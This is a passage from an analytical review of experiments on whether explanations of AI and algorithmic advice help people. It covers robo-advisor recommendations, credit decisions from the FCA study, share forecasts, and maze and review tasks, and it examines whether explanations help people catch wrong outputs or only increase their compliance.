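A person's position is 0 if they hold the conservative portfolio, 1 if they hold the aggressive one and 0.5 if they are exactly halfway between. Pass-through is the difference in average position between people shown the aggressive advice and people shown the conservative advice, adjusted for where each person started. This method is useful for a task with no correct answer because it isolates the influence of the advice. People in both groups also revise their first choice for their own reasons, but those changes cancel out in the comparison.

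The recommendations had considerable influence, unlike the free advice that the German brokerage customers ignored. Overall pass-through was 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.43. Four in five participants changed their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation they had seen, typically about half of the way. They also ended up slightly closer to the recommendation they had not seen, as expected, since the two lay in broadly similar directions from most starting portfolios. Once the researchers allowed for this overlap, the unseen recommendation had no detectable influence.

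The effect of the reasons is much less clear. Pass-through was 0.324 for people who saw only the numbers and 0.412 for people who also read the rationale. The difference of 0.089 has a p-value of 0.179, so Choi and colleagues report no detectable effect, which is correct. It would be a mistake to read this as a finding that rationales do nothing. The two estimates have standard errors of 0.046 and 0.047, and the standard error of the difference between them is

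$$\sqrt{0.046^2+0.047^2}\approx 0.066.$$

The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about −0.04 to +0.22. The paragraph could therefore make the advice anywhere from slightly less influential to about two thirds more influential than the numbers alone. An effect at the upper end would matter to firms and regulators.

This experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 (about 2.8 times the standard error) at the usual 5% threshold. An effect that large would be more than half the influence that the advice had without reasons. If the true effect is the observed 0.089, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and a reliable test would need roughly 1,700 people. Choi and colleagues similarly say that they can rule out effects about as large as the average response to the advice, but not smaller ones, on other outcomes such as the distance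 between people's final portfolios and the recommendation.

If rationales do lead people to follow more of the advice, the texts used here suggest that people would be complying with it rather than judging it better. GPT-4 Turbo's rationale described its portfolio as "balanced", and GPT-4o's opened with the aim of balancing stability and returns. Either rationale would have presented a saver's portfolio to her as the sensible compromise, although one portfolio held three times as much in high-risk products as the other.

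The aggressive rationale also contained a claim that a careful reader could have challenged. According to this rationale, the portfolio left out Products 5, 6, 9 and 10 because of high volatility or a tendency towards negative returns. Yet 30% of the money went into Product 11, which was more volatile than three of those four. Its standard deviation was 27%, compared with 11% for Product 5, and the figures were in the table on the same screen. Recent losses could still justify leaving out some of the four, but volatility cannot explain the choice. The experiment did not record whether anyone noticed the inconsistency.

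The information the rationales left out may matter more. After choosing, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but the researchers calculated that this was true for 3%. These overconfident participants revised their portfolios as much as anyone else but moved less towards the advice. Some may have adopted the belief afterwards to justify their choice. Still, a one-line comparison of the two portfolios' expected return and risk would have corrected the error, and neither rationale included one.

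### Reasons after the adviser has failed

The French clients and the Korean savers had to judge an adviser they had not seen at work. By contrast, in a 2021 experiment done partly at the financial software company Intuit, Ben David and colleagues studied people who received advice repeatedly, including on one bad day. The experiment is among the early results often cited to support the claim that explanations increase the uptake of automated advice.

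The researchers had 449 American players run a lemonade stand for 14 simulated days. Each morning, players saw the price of lemons and a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time, then decided how many cups to make, up to ten. They kept their earnings, in coins worth two cents each. From the third day, an adviser recommended a number after players had chosen their own, and they could switch to it. One group believed the adviser was a human expert. The other four believed it was an algorithm and saw either no explanation, a general description, the version that mentioned previous sales and market demand, or the version that stated the algorithm's accuracy.

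Players could check very little in any of these explanations. After the same general description, the accuracy version continued, "the algorithm recommendation, with 90 percent certainty, is to make 6 cups". The feature-based version was no easier to check, and it did not reflect how the recommendation was actually made. Demand in the game depended only on the weather and chance, not on a player's previous sales, and the experimenters had set the "recommendation" to match the upcoming demand. Trying to work out how past sales led to six cups would therefore not have helped a player judge the advice.

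On the first day of advice, 73% of the players who saw the accuracy figure followed the recommendation, compared with an average of 57% for the other explanations. The feature-based explanation made no detectable difference at this point. Once players had seen four days of perfect advice, the accuracy figure no longer increased adoption. Adoption across all groups had reached 85.5%, and players with the accuracy figure were slightly less likely to follow the adviser than those who had no explanation.

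The advice was set up to fail on day 7. The forecast was sunny and the adviser recommended ten cups, but nobody bought any. The next day, the share of players who followed the advice fell by 41% in relative terms in the group without an explanation, from about 91% to 54%. The relative fall was 16% with the feature-based explanation and 21% with the accuracy figure.

There is a good case that the players with fuller explanations were being sensibly patient, rather than failing to learn because of the explanation. The failed advice was reasonable when the adviser gave it. Given the forecast and the odds in the game, a player working alone would have done best to make about nine cups, which would have lost her about 4.5 coins that day. The adviser's ten cups lost her about 5. The players without an explanation were wrong to abandon a good adviser over a difference of about half a coin.

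The stated accuracy could also have changed how much the failure lowered players' estimates of the adviser. A player who starts out knowing nothing might treat the adviser as if it had already been right once and wrong once. After four correct recommendations, she estimates a 5 in 6 chance (83%) that the next will be right, and the failure lowers this to 5 in 7 (71%). Another player might believe the 90% figure as firmly as if she had already seen the adviser succeed in 18 of 20 rounds. After the same four correct recommendations, the failure lowers her estimate only from 92% to 88%. Both players are reasoning correctly, but the second has better information, because the adviser was right in about 90% of the rounds.

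But a player who excuses an error because of the 90 percent figure is justified only if that figure is accurate, and she cannot check it in five rounds. An adviser that is right only 60 percent of the time will still get at least four out of five right about a third of the time. If the experimenters had given the same figure for that adviser, players would have had the same reason to excuse its errors. The sentence may just as well have led players to discount evidence of the adviser's errors.

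The feature-based version makes this less comfortable interpretation harder to dismiss. It included no information about how often the adviser failed, so it gave players no reason to expect occasional failures, and its description of the method was untrue. Yet it reduced the fall at least as much as the accuracy figure did. Players may have inferred that an adviser using more information must be better on average. That is often a fair guess, but in this game the wording alone prompted it.

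Explanations also increased the amount players would pay for the advice. On the last day, Ben David and colleagues asked players how much they would give to keep receiving it. Players without an explanation offered an average of 1.0 coins, while players with any of the three explanations, even the general description, offered 1.8. All of them had received advice of the same quality.

The evidence for each of these effects is weak. The p-values were 0.029 for first adoption, and 0.0498 and 0.0445 for the smaller falls after the failure. The researchers compared several groups on several days, and these results would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for even a dozen comparisons. A repeat of the experiment could easily show a smaller effect, or none.

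The largest change in adoption had little to do with explanations. From day 11, players could switch on an automatic mode that made the decision for them without showing the recommendation first, so they could not question it before it took effect. Adoption, counting both automatic and manual use, jumped from 66% to 94%, only four days after the adviser had failed. Ben David and colleagues think that people were glad to hand over a tiresome decision and note that the stakes were low, which must have helped. But Lambrecht and colleagues saw something similar over ten weeks with larger sums, when they made their robo-advisor's recommendations take effect by default.

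### Does it matter what the reason is?

If people respond to explanations because they weigh the content, a full explanation should work better than an empty one. *Humans in XAI* (2024) comes close to testing this in an experiment with 742 people in Europe and North America. Participants chose between lotteries with different levels of risk, for a prize of up to €3.85. A cartoon-like robot called Floka then recommended the level that best fitted their answers to a risk questionnaire, much as a robo-advisor does, and they chose again.

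The control group learned only that Floka had calculated the advice from their personality profile. The other groups received one of four explanations:

| What Floka added to the advice | Moved in the advised direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 50.7% |
| A flat assertion that any other decision was inappropriate | 57.9% |
| Every questionnaire answer used, with its effect on the result | 58.1% |
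| A warning that the participant's current mood could distort her judgement | 60.6% |
| Three selected arguments based on her answers | 61.5% |

The percentages leave out people whose first choice already matched the advice, and they count anyone who moved in the advised direction, even partway or too far. Participants were equally likely to follow the advice whether they read the full account or the flat assertion, even though only the full account listed answers that they could check for any that misrepresented them.

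Most of the differences from the control group could be due to chance. The exception is the three selected arguments, which made people about 11 percentage points more likely to take the advice, after adjustment for their age, education and first choice. Across all four explanations combined, 60% of people took the advice, compared with 51% of the control group. The 95% interval for that difference runs from just below zero to about 18 points, so it is suggestive at best, and the comparison was not planned in advance.

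Among people who moved in the advised direction, however, those without an explanation ended up closer to Floka's recommendation than those given the full account, the flat assertion or the warning about mood. The explanations may have led some people who were only partly convinced to move part of the way, which would raise the number of followers but lower their average closeness to the recommendation. If a study reported only one of these measures, explanations could appear to increase or reduce reliance, depending on which one it reported.

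Floka never gave deliberately bad advice. As with the French chart and the Korean rationales, the experiment can show how many people the reasons persuaded, but not whether those people were right to follow the advice.

### What acceptance can reveal

Acceptance data can still rule out some effects. If the French chart had made clients ten points more likely to accept any recommendation, sound or not, acceptance would have risen by ten points, but the upper end of the confidence interval is about four. So the chart did not produce a large, general increase in compliance among people who went on to sign, which is evidence against the view that every explanation strongly pushes people to buy.

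The same data cannot show that the chart left people's judgement unchanged. With $p$ as the share of recommendations that are sound, the change in acceptance, $\Delta A$, combines the changes in how often people follow sound advice ($\Delta S$) and unsound advice ($\Delta U$):

$$\Delta A = p\,\Delta S + (1-p)\,\Delta U.$$

Nobody knows $p$ for the French firm, but suppose it is 90%. The observed rise of 0.6 points would then fit each of these cases equally well:

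| Change in following sound advice | Change in following unsound advice | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| +2.9 points | −20 points | +0.6 points |
| +0.6 points | +0.6 points | +0.6 points |
| −1.6 points | +20 points | +0.6 points |

The chart is an excellent safeguard in the top row but does serious harm in the bottom row. Because only a tenth of the advice is unsound, even a 20-point change in how often people accept it moves overall acceptance by 2 points, which is too little for a trial of 4,645 contracts to detect. Such changes become even harder to detect as the adviser improves, because fewer of its recommendations are unsound.

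An increase in how often people follow advice can be as misleading as a finding of no change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several types of input, counted right and wrong advice separately. People followed 74.6% of the correct advice when it came with written explanations, up from 69.9% without them. But they overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference well within chance, and the analysis showed no sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

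Neither pass-through nor acceptance measures whether the advice suits the person who follows it. If every Korean saver had copied the recommendation exactly, pass-through would have been 1, even if a 54-year-old with no other savings had ended up with 60% of her pension in high-risk products. To test whether explanations protect someone like her, researchers have to know beforehand which recommendations are wrong, as Belton and colleagues did when they planted errors in loan decisions.

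## Do explanations help people reject wrong financial outputs?

Few researchers have planted errors in financial tasks and counted how many of the errors people catch when given different explanations. Their experiments have mostly used credit decisions and share-price forecasts. The largest is the FCA's credit study, and its results cast doubt on the assumption that a fuller explanation protects people better.

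### Five credit decisions, three of them wrong

Belton and colleagues recruited 8,860 participants through Prolific, an online panel, and asked them to imagine applying for a credit card. For each of five applications, participants saw a profile, which they had to treat as true, and a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They then accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for each correct answer.

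The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Data list:** all six facts available to the algorithm, with sources and averages, but not which ones it had used.
- **Factor table:** only the facts it had used, with their importance and effect.
- **Combined table:** the factor table plus sources and averages.
- **Combined table with rule:** the same again, plus the exact rule behind the decision.

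All three wrong decisions were rejections. One rested on wrong data, the false debt record. The other two rested on accurate data but flawed logic, since the algorithm judged one high earner on a single debt and ignored another's income. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how often each group judged each decision correctly:

| Decision | Data list | Factor table | Combined | Combined with rule |
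|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96.3% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Correct rejection | 93.6% | 95.0% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| Wrong: false debt record | 92.5% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 93.0% |
| Wrong: single debt decided it | 76.8% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| Wrong: income ignored | 51.3% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 31.5% |
| All five | 82.1% | 79.8% | 78.8% | 74.7% |

All four groups accepted the correct decisions about equally often, so none of the explanations made people more trusting or more suspicious in general. On the wrong decisions, people with the factor table or the combined table caught the false debt record about 3 points more often than people with the data list, but they challenged flawed logic 5 to 15 points less often. Adding the rule made them worse at catching every kind of error. When planning the experiment, the researchers chose 5 points as a difference worth detecting. The gain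 on the false record is smaller than that, and all the losses on flawed logic are larger.

The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of decisions the researchers chose, and they overstate how well participants judged those decisions. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every rejection, without reading beyond the outcome, would have scored 80%, higher than three of the four groups. Participants clearly did read further, since nearly all of them accepted the correct rejection.

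Which explanation catches more errors in practice would depend on what usually goes wrong. Compared with the data list, the factor table raised detection of the false record by 2.9 points and lowered detection of flawed logic by an average of 8.3 points. If $q$ is the share of errors that come from wrong data, the factor table catches more errors overall only when

$$2.9\,q > 8.3\,(1-q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > 0.74.$$

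The factor table would be the better choice only if about three errors in four were wrong data. This may understate the factor table's value, because a lender can fix a false record more easily if the applicant points to it. Participants who challenged a decision also chose from several reasons for doing so. About 76% of people with the factor table both challenged the false record and blamed wrong data, compared with 64% of those with the data list. When the error was ignored income, about 31% of people with the data list challenged the decision and gave the right reason, compared with 16% of those with the factor table.

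People were happier with the fuller explanations. In the group that saw the rule, 79% said they had enough information, compared with 62% of the group that saw the data list, even though the rule group made the worst judgments. Only 34% of the rule group picked the correct description of the algorithm's role in the decision, compared with 46% of the data-list group.

The three groups that learned more about how the algorithm worked also reported more confidence, at 76% to 79% compared with 72%. Belton and colleagues see a disconnect between how able people feel and how well they judge. The wording of the question weakens this interpretation a little. Participants reported how confident they would feel disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong", and someone could answer truthfully that they would feel confident yet still fail to notice the error.

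### Why did more explanation catch fewer errors?

The applicant rejected over a single debt shows what may have happened. People with the data list saw this:

| Information | Applicant | Average past applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Debt collection accounts, last 24 months | 1 | 0.10 |
| Late payments, last 24 months | 0 | 0.14 |
| Credit already paid off | 100% | 47% |
| Share of credit limit in use | 11% | 38% |
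| Annual income | £180,000 | £43,166 |
| Credit limit | £6,000 | £10,257 |

One of the applicant's figures counts against her and most of the others look excellent, so readers had to weigh them up, and 77% decided that the rejection was a mistake. Her factor table had one row, which listed her debt collection account as the most important factor and showed that it had lowered her chance of approval. The fullest version added the rule, which rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts, meaning one or more.

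Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether it followed that logic rather than whether the logic is any good. They call this the role of confirmatory information. The applicant has one account, and one is more than 0.5, so the decision looks correct. The rule for the applicant whose income the algorithm ignored gives participants even more to check. She had no debt collection accounts, but she had one late payment, had paid off 2% of her credit and was using 80% of her limit. Each figure satisfies a condition in the rule, so a participant could tick off all four without thinking about her income. She was using £1,600 of her £2,000 limit, which was about two days' income for her.

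The other hypothesis, which the researchers call the salience of errors, is that a simple mistake is easier to spot when there is less to read. The applicant's profile showed no debt collection accounts, but the lender's message falsely showed one. People had to find that "1" among six rows in the data list, whereas it was the only row in the factor table. The researchers add that the factor table's advantage might reverse for an algorithm that considers many factors, because the table would then be longer than the data list.

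Salience cannot explain why people failed to catch the flawed logic. For the applicant with a single debt, the data list contained the most information, and people did best with it. The confirmation hypothesis fits those results better, but the data list differs from the other explanations in too many ways for the results to prove it. Everyone could see the £180,000 income in the applicant's profile, but only the data list repeated it, next to an average of £43,166. That reminder alone might have led more people to challenge the output.

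The better evidence comes from the two groups whose explanations differed only in whether they included the rule. Including it cut correct challenges by 12 points for the single debt, 5 for the ignored income and 2 for the false record. But participants may have challenged less for another reason. Every message warned that the lender would reconsider only for a "valid, appropriate reason", and participants who saw that the lender had applied its own rule may have concluded that they had no such reason. Payment for correct answers should have discouraged this, but participants had to decide whether to challenge the decision, which is not quite the same as judging whether it was wrong.

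Whatever the mechanism, the explanations that least helped people challenge flawed logic described the algorithm accurately. A factor table with one row shows that the algorithm considered only one fact, which is enough for an alert reader to spot the flaw. The data list did not show which facts had counted. Yet people challenged the flawed decision more often when they could not see the flaw and had to judge the applicant for themselves.

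### From credit decisions to advice

Every group in the experiment received an explanation. Belton and colleagues used the data list as the baseline because they thought they would learn little from asking people to judge a decision without any information about how the lender had made it. The results therefore rank four explanations against one another, but they don't show whether a factor table is worse than no explanation or only worse than a good list of data.

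These were also decisions about an applicant, whereas a robo-advisor gives advice directly to the investor. A rejected applicant has a motive to look for mistakes. An investor whose robo-advisor recommends the portfolio she was hoping for has much less reason to look, and may need more help from the explanation. But she can compare the advice with her own circumstances, while the participants knew their applicant only from a six-line profile.

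### Share forecasts that were wrong half the time

An earlier experiment did include decisions without an explanation. *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) reports on 184 people with little or no trading experience who each made four decisions about buying or selling $100 of shares. They saw a price chart, five market indicators, and a model's forecast of whether the price would rise over the next week, along with the model's confidence in that forecast. Each correct decision earned them £0.50. The model was right about 71% of the time on past data, but the researchers chose which forecasts to show so that half were wrong.

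Each person made one decision without an explanation and one with each of three types of explanation, which the researchers matched to styles of reasoning. The inductive explanation showed three past days with similar indicators. The abductive one was feature-based and coloured each indicator by how strongly it had pushed the forecast up or down. The deductive one gave a rule with thresholds.

Cau and colleagues report most of their results as regression coefficients. Converted into percentages, these show how often people followed the forecast:

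| Explanation | Confident model, right | Confident model, wrong | Unsure model, right | Unsure model, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 63% | 46% | 37% |
| Similar past days | 39% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Weight of each indicator | 46% | 41% | 33% | 52% |
| Rule | 55% | 54% | 39% | 55% |

Cau and colleagues conclude that weights and rules encourage appropriate trust when the model's confidence is high, and that designers should omit explanations when it is low. The left half of the table supports them. When confidence was high, the weights made people 7 points more likely to follow a right forecast and 22 points less likely to follow a wrong one.

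But that success depends on a strange baseline, in which people who saw no explanation followed the confident model far more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Novices had no way of knowing which forecasts would fail, so this gap probably comes from chance or a few misleading charts. Each percentage is based on about 46 decisions, so two percentages must differ by about 20 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

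Averaging over both levels of confidence removes some of this noise and most of the benefit. The rule made people 4 points more likely to follow right forecasts and 5 points more likely to follow wrong ones, which is consistent with greater compliance. The weights lowered both by about 3 points. Even in the most favourable case, with weights from a confident model, participants made the right decision 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

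The task may have been too hard for any explanation to help. Most people can understand a credit applicant's income and debts, but a momentum indicator means little to a novice, however clearly the software displays its weight. When asked which parts of the screen had helped them decide, participants ranked the explanation last.

### Loan requests and the model's confidence

Two of the same researchers, Cau and Spano (2025), later used an easier-to-follow task in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*. They had 288 people act as the lender and approve or reject eight loan requests, after eight practice rounds with feedback. One group worked alone and another saw a model's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy. Four more groups also saw an explanation: similar past applicants, a bar chart of each factor's weight, a rule, or counterfactuals.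 A counterfactual is a changed version of the application that would have received the opposite prediction, such as the same applicant asking for a smaller loan.

Participants learned that the model had been 83% accurate in tests, but three of its eight predictions in the experiment were wrong. People who saw the predictions followed 69% of the right ones and 77% of the wrong ones, so they failed to tell the two apart.

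The model's stated confidence strongly affected participants, who followed about 84% of its high-confidence predictions and 61% of its low-confidence ones. This worked against them because two of the four high-confidence predictions were wrong, compared with one of the four low-confidence ones. Following confident predictions more often would have been sensible if the model had been well calibrated. The experiment shows that people respond to a confidence figure, but it provides little evidence about whether a well-calibrated one would help them. The same limitation applies to the 90% figure that led lemonade-stand players to forgive a failed adviser.

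Feature-based bars did not make people significantly more accurate, although Cau and Spano had expected them to do best. Direct comparisons found no significant difference between any of the groups. Only counterfactuals gave a hint of better judgement. In a follow-up analysis, they raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the model was wrong, but by only 0.03 (0.87 − 0.84) when it was right. People shown counterfactuals thus seem to have resisted more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones.

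This result is weak evidence. Each group had about 48 people and three wrong predictions, the researchers ran many such follow-up tests, and the baseline group appears to have had no AI at all, rather than predictions without explanations. Still, the result contrasts with the credit study. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than the bar chart, so the explanation that may have helped them most was one they liked less. A counterfactual shows readers the opposite outcome, which might prompt them to consider it, while a rule only gives them something to confirm.

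### Does it help to enjoy thinking?

In the loan experiment, people who scored high on need for cognition, the degree to which someone enjoys effortful thinking, were no more accurate with explanations than people who scored low. If explanations work by letting people check an output, they should work best for people who enjoy that kind of effort.

Cau and Spano looked more closely at the errors in a later paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), which reanalysed the loan data together with data from an experiment in which people screened job applicants. They compared feature-based explanations of a single case with rules and with summaries of how the model works in general. When the model was right, people with feature-based explanations had 46% higher odds of deciding correctly, enough to raise a 50% chance to 59%.

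When the model was wrong and unsure, feature-based explanations seemed to make people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy its answer, and people with a high need for cognition more likely to copy it. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking engage with the listed factors and persuade themselves that the prediction is right. This is plausible, and it would weaken the view that motivated clients will use explanations to catch mistakes.

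The evidence for this is weak. It comes from 133 decisions, with a p-value of 0.041, and the loan decisions among them are from the experiment already described, so they do not independently confirm its result. The analysis also left out cases where the model is wrong and confident, which matter most for overreliance. It is too early to give clients different explanations based on their personality.

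### What people may learn from an explanation

An explanation could also affect the decisions a person later makes alone, by teaching her which facts matter. *Explainable AI and Information Processing* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) describes a lending game designed to measure this. In each round, a player could keep 10 units of money or pass them to a borrower. If she passed them on, she ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if he didn't. The player knew ten things about each borrower, such as how patient or competitive he was. The borrowers were real people whose choices the researchers had recorded earlier.

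The 607 players first judged ten borrowers without help from a model. They then judged 20 others with the model's predictions, and 301 of the players also saw coloured bars showing how each trait had affected the prediction. Everyone then judged the first ten borrowers again without the model. Players did not find out who had repaid until the end, so they could not learn from results. If players who saw the bars changed the weight they gave to a trait more than those who saw only predictions, the bars must have caused the difference.

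The model was right about 69.8% of the time, and none of its mistakes were planted. The bars show reasonably well which factors influenced the model, but not whether those factors should have influenced it. A player who comes to distrust competitive people because of a long red bar may be learning a real pattern or one of the model's errors, and she would apply either to decisions she makes without the model. Counting only how often players followed right and wrong outputs at the time would miss this effect.

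### The planted errors side by side

The table covers the experiments in which researchers controlled how many outputs were wrong. For the credit study, "caught" means that people challenged the wrong decision.

| Experiment | Share wrong | Explanation compared | When the output was right | When the output was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belton and colleagues, 8,860 people, credit decisions | 3 of 5 | Factor table against data list | No clear change | False record caught 3 points more often; flawed logic 5 and 11 points less often |
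| Same experiment | 3 of 5 | Rule added to combined table | No clear change | Caught 2 to 12 points less often |
| Cau and colleagues, 184 people, share trades | Half | Weights against none | Followed about 3 points less often | Followed about 3 points less often |
| Same experiment | Half | Rule against none | Followed 4 points more often | Followed 5 points more often |
| Cau and Spano, 288 people, loan requests | 3 of 8 | Counterfactuals, probably against no AI | Almost no change in correct decisions | More correct decisions, on weak evidence |
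| Cau and Spano, 242 people, loans and job applicants | 3 of 8 for loans | Feature-based against rules or summaries | More correct decisions | Depended on need for cognition, on weak evidence |

The credit study deserves the most weight by far, because of its size and because it compared different kinds of error. It is also the only study in which an explanation clearly helped people catch an error, which was a false record they could compare with a fact in front of them. In both rows about rules, people left more wrong outputs unchallenged when they saw an explanation, although the trading result could easily be chance.

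Errors were far more common in all of these experiments than they would be in a service people would willingly use. Suppose that only 5% of a lender's decisions were wrong, with the same mix of errors as in the credit study, and that applicants were as alert as the participants. Of every 1,000 decisions, 50 would be wrong. People shown the data list would leave about 13 of those unchallenged, and people shown the rule about 19. Each group would also fail to accept nearly 50 of the 950 correct decisions, so the lender could receive more mistaken complaints than justified ones. Real applicants would probably catch fewer errors, since nobody pays them to look and most of the decisions they see are correct.

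## When can a user check an explanation?

In the FCA's credit study, a fuller explanation helped participants catch only one of the planted errors, a false debt record, which was also the only one they could check directly. In experiments outside finance, marked routes have helped people through mazes, while highlighted words and written arguments have often given little help to people judging reviews or logic problems. Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on whether the reader can use it to test the answer.

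### Checking without solving

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. For that, checking the answer has to take less effort than working it out from scratch. Their main example is a maze that an AI has labeled solvable. Without an explanation, a person can accept that answer, ignore it or search the maze herself, in which case the AI has saved her no work. If the AI also draws a path, she can trace it from the entrance. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, however the AI arrived at it.

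NP-complete problems can also be much harder to solve than to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an enormous search, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection once.

Suppose an AI forecasts that a share will rise and lists momentum and trading volume as its main factors. The reader learns from the list what influenced the forecast, but not whether the share will rise. The forecast can be wrong even if its factors are sensible, and a reader who rejects a forecast because its factors are silly may be rejecting good advice. Even if she rejects a bad forecast, she still has to make her own.

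Two explanations can have the same format even though only one lets a user check the answer. Fok and Weld compare two AI systems that explain their answers by highlighting text. One answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that proves the answer. The other calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

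On this argument, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A path drawn by a different method from the one that produced the AI's answer would be unfaithful, but a user could check the answer with it just as well. The decision rule in the credit study was faithful, but it didn't let users test whether the decision was right.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Of the other 24, which include a share-price task and a lending task, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence as they did with the explanation.

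That pattern is less decisive than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known. One of the five successes, a trivia game, is also disputable, because an earlier paper that Fok and Weld co-wrote listed it among the experiments where people and AI together did not beat the AI alone. The argument is persuasive mainly because it explains why mazes and forecasts should differ, and because other researchers had already tested its central idea by varying how much effort checking took.

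### More agreement with right and wrong answers

The earlier paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), did much to start the dispute. Researchers had often reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those experiments the AI was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with it more, including blind trust, would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate.

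The researchers recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. After screening, about 100 people remained in each group.

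The AI's advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations made no measurable difference. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting its answer reached 88%. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out in the averages.

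The logic questions most resemble financial advice with a written rationale. The explanations for correct answers came from a preparation book, and a member of the research team wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone and at the same length. Readers therefore saw a competent argument for whichever answer the AI chose, and judging it took much the same reasoning as answering the question.

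The book reviews were an exception, because highlights made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see, so participants may have learned to discount the AI. This result fits the idea that people resist a wrong answer when they can easily work out the right one, but not the idea that every explanation persuades.

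### What happened when checking became cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) directly tested how the effort of checking affects overreliance. Across five studies, 731 people tried to find which of four possible exits from a maze was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some groups, it also highlighted its path to that exit, and the path passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

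The highlighted path did not affect overreliance in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, since people could solve those mazes easily. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

They then made the explanation harder to use by giving the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right, down"). People who read the list accepted wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people who got no explanation. In another version, the highlighted path changed colour where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. However, only 15 people saw that version, and an AI that could detect its own mistakes well enough to mark them could avoid making them.

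In a further study with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

A simplified version of their reasoning shows how the results fit together. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is right. Let $L$ be the loss from following wrong advice, $s$ the effort of solving the problem alone and $v$ the effort of checking the advice with the explanation, with all three measured in pounds. Assume that checking always reveals any error.

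| What the person does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Follows the advice unchecked | $(1-p)L$ |
| Ignores it and solves the problem | $s$ |
| Checks it, and solves the problem only if the check fails | $v+(1-p)s$ |

Checking is the cheapest course only when

$$v < p\,s \quad\text{and}\quad v < (1-p)(L-s).$$

The left-hand condition is Fok and Weld's requirement that checking should take less effort than solving. It is hard to meet in a small maze, where $s$ is tiny, or with written directions, where $v$ is large. The right-hand condition is that checking must also be worth the effort, and a larger bonus helps to meet it by raising $L$.

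Suppose bad fund advice would cost a client £300, and choosing a fund herself would take four hours, which she values at £15 an hour. Catching bad advice would then save her £240, after counting the time she spends choosing a fund. If the adviser is right nine times in ten, checking is worth up to £24 to her, or 96 minutes of her time. If it is right 99 times in 100, checking is worth up to £2.40, or just under ten minutes. A client who skips a long explanation from a good adviser may therefore be sensible. The more accurate the adviser, the quicker its explanations must be to check if clients are to catch its remaining mistakes.

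The maze task favours this theory because every puzzle has a definite answer and every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether the results extend to uncertain decisions or imperfect explanations, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also expresses doubt that the theory generalises. The theory also assumes that people know whether they have checked anything. The dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) reports that explanations can give people an illusion of understanding, which may lead them to overrely on the AI.

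### When there is little to check

People can barely tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones without help, which makes the reviews a good test of the other extreme. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people each judge 16 reviews before and after seeing an AI's verdict on each one. Half of the verdicts were wrong by design. One group also saw the words that had influenced the AI most.

With the highlighted words, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because simply following it more often would also have lowered self-reliance significantly.

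The numbers do not support so firm a conclusion. Subtracting self-reliance from 100% gives the share of cases in which people dropped a right answer for a wrong one:

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
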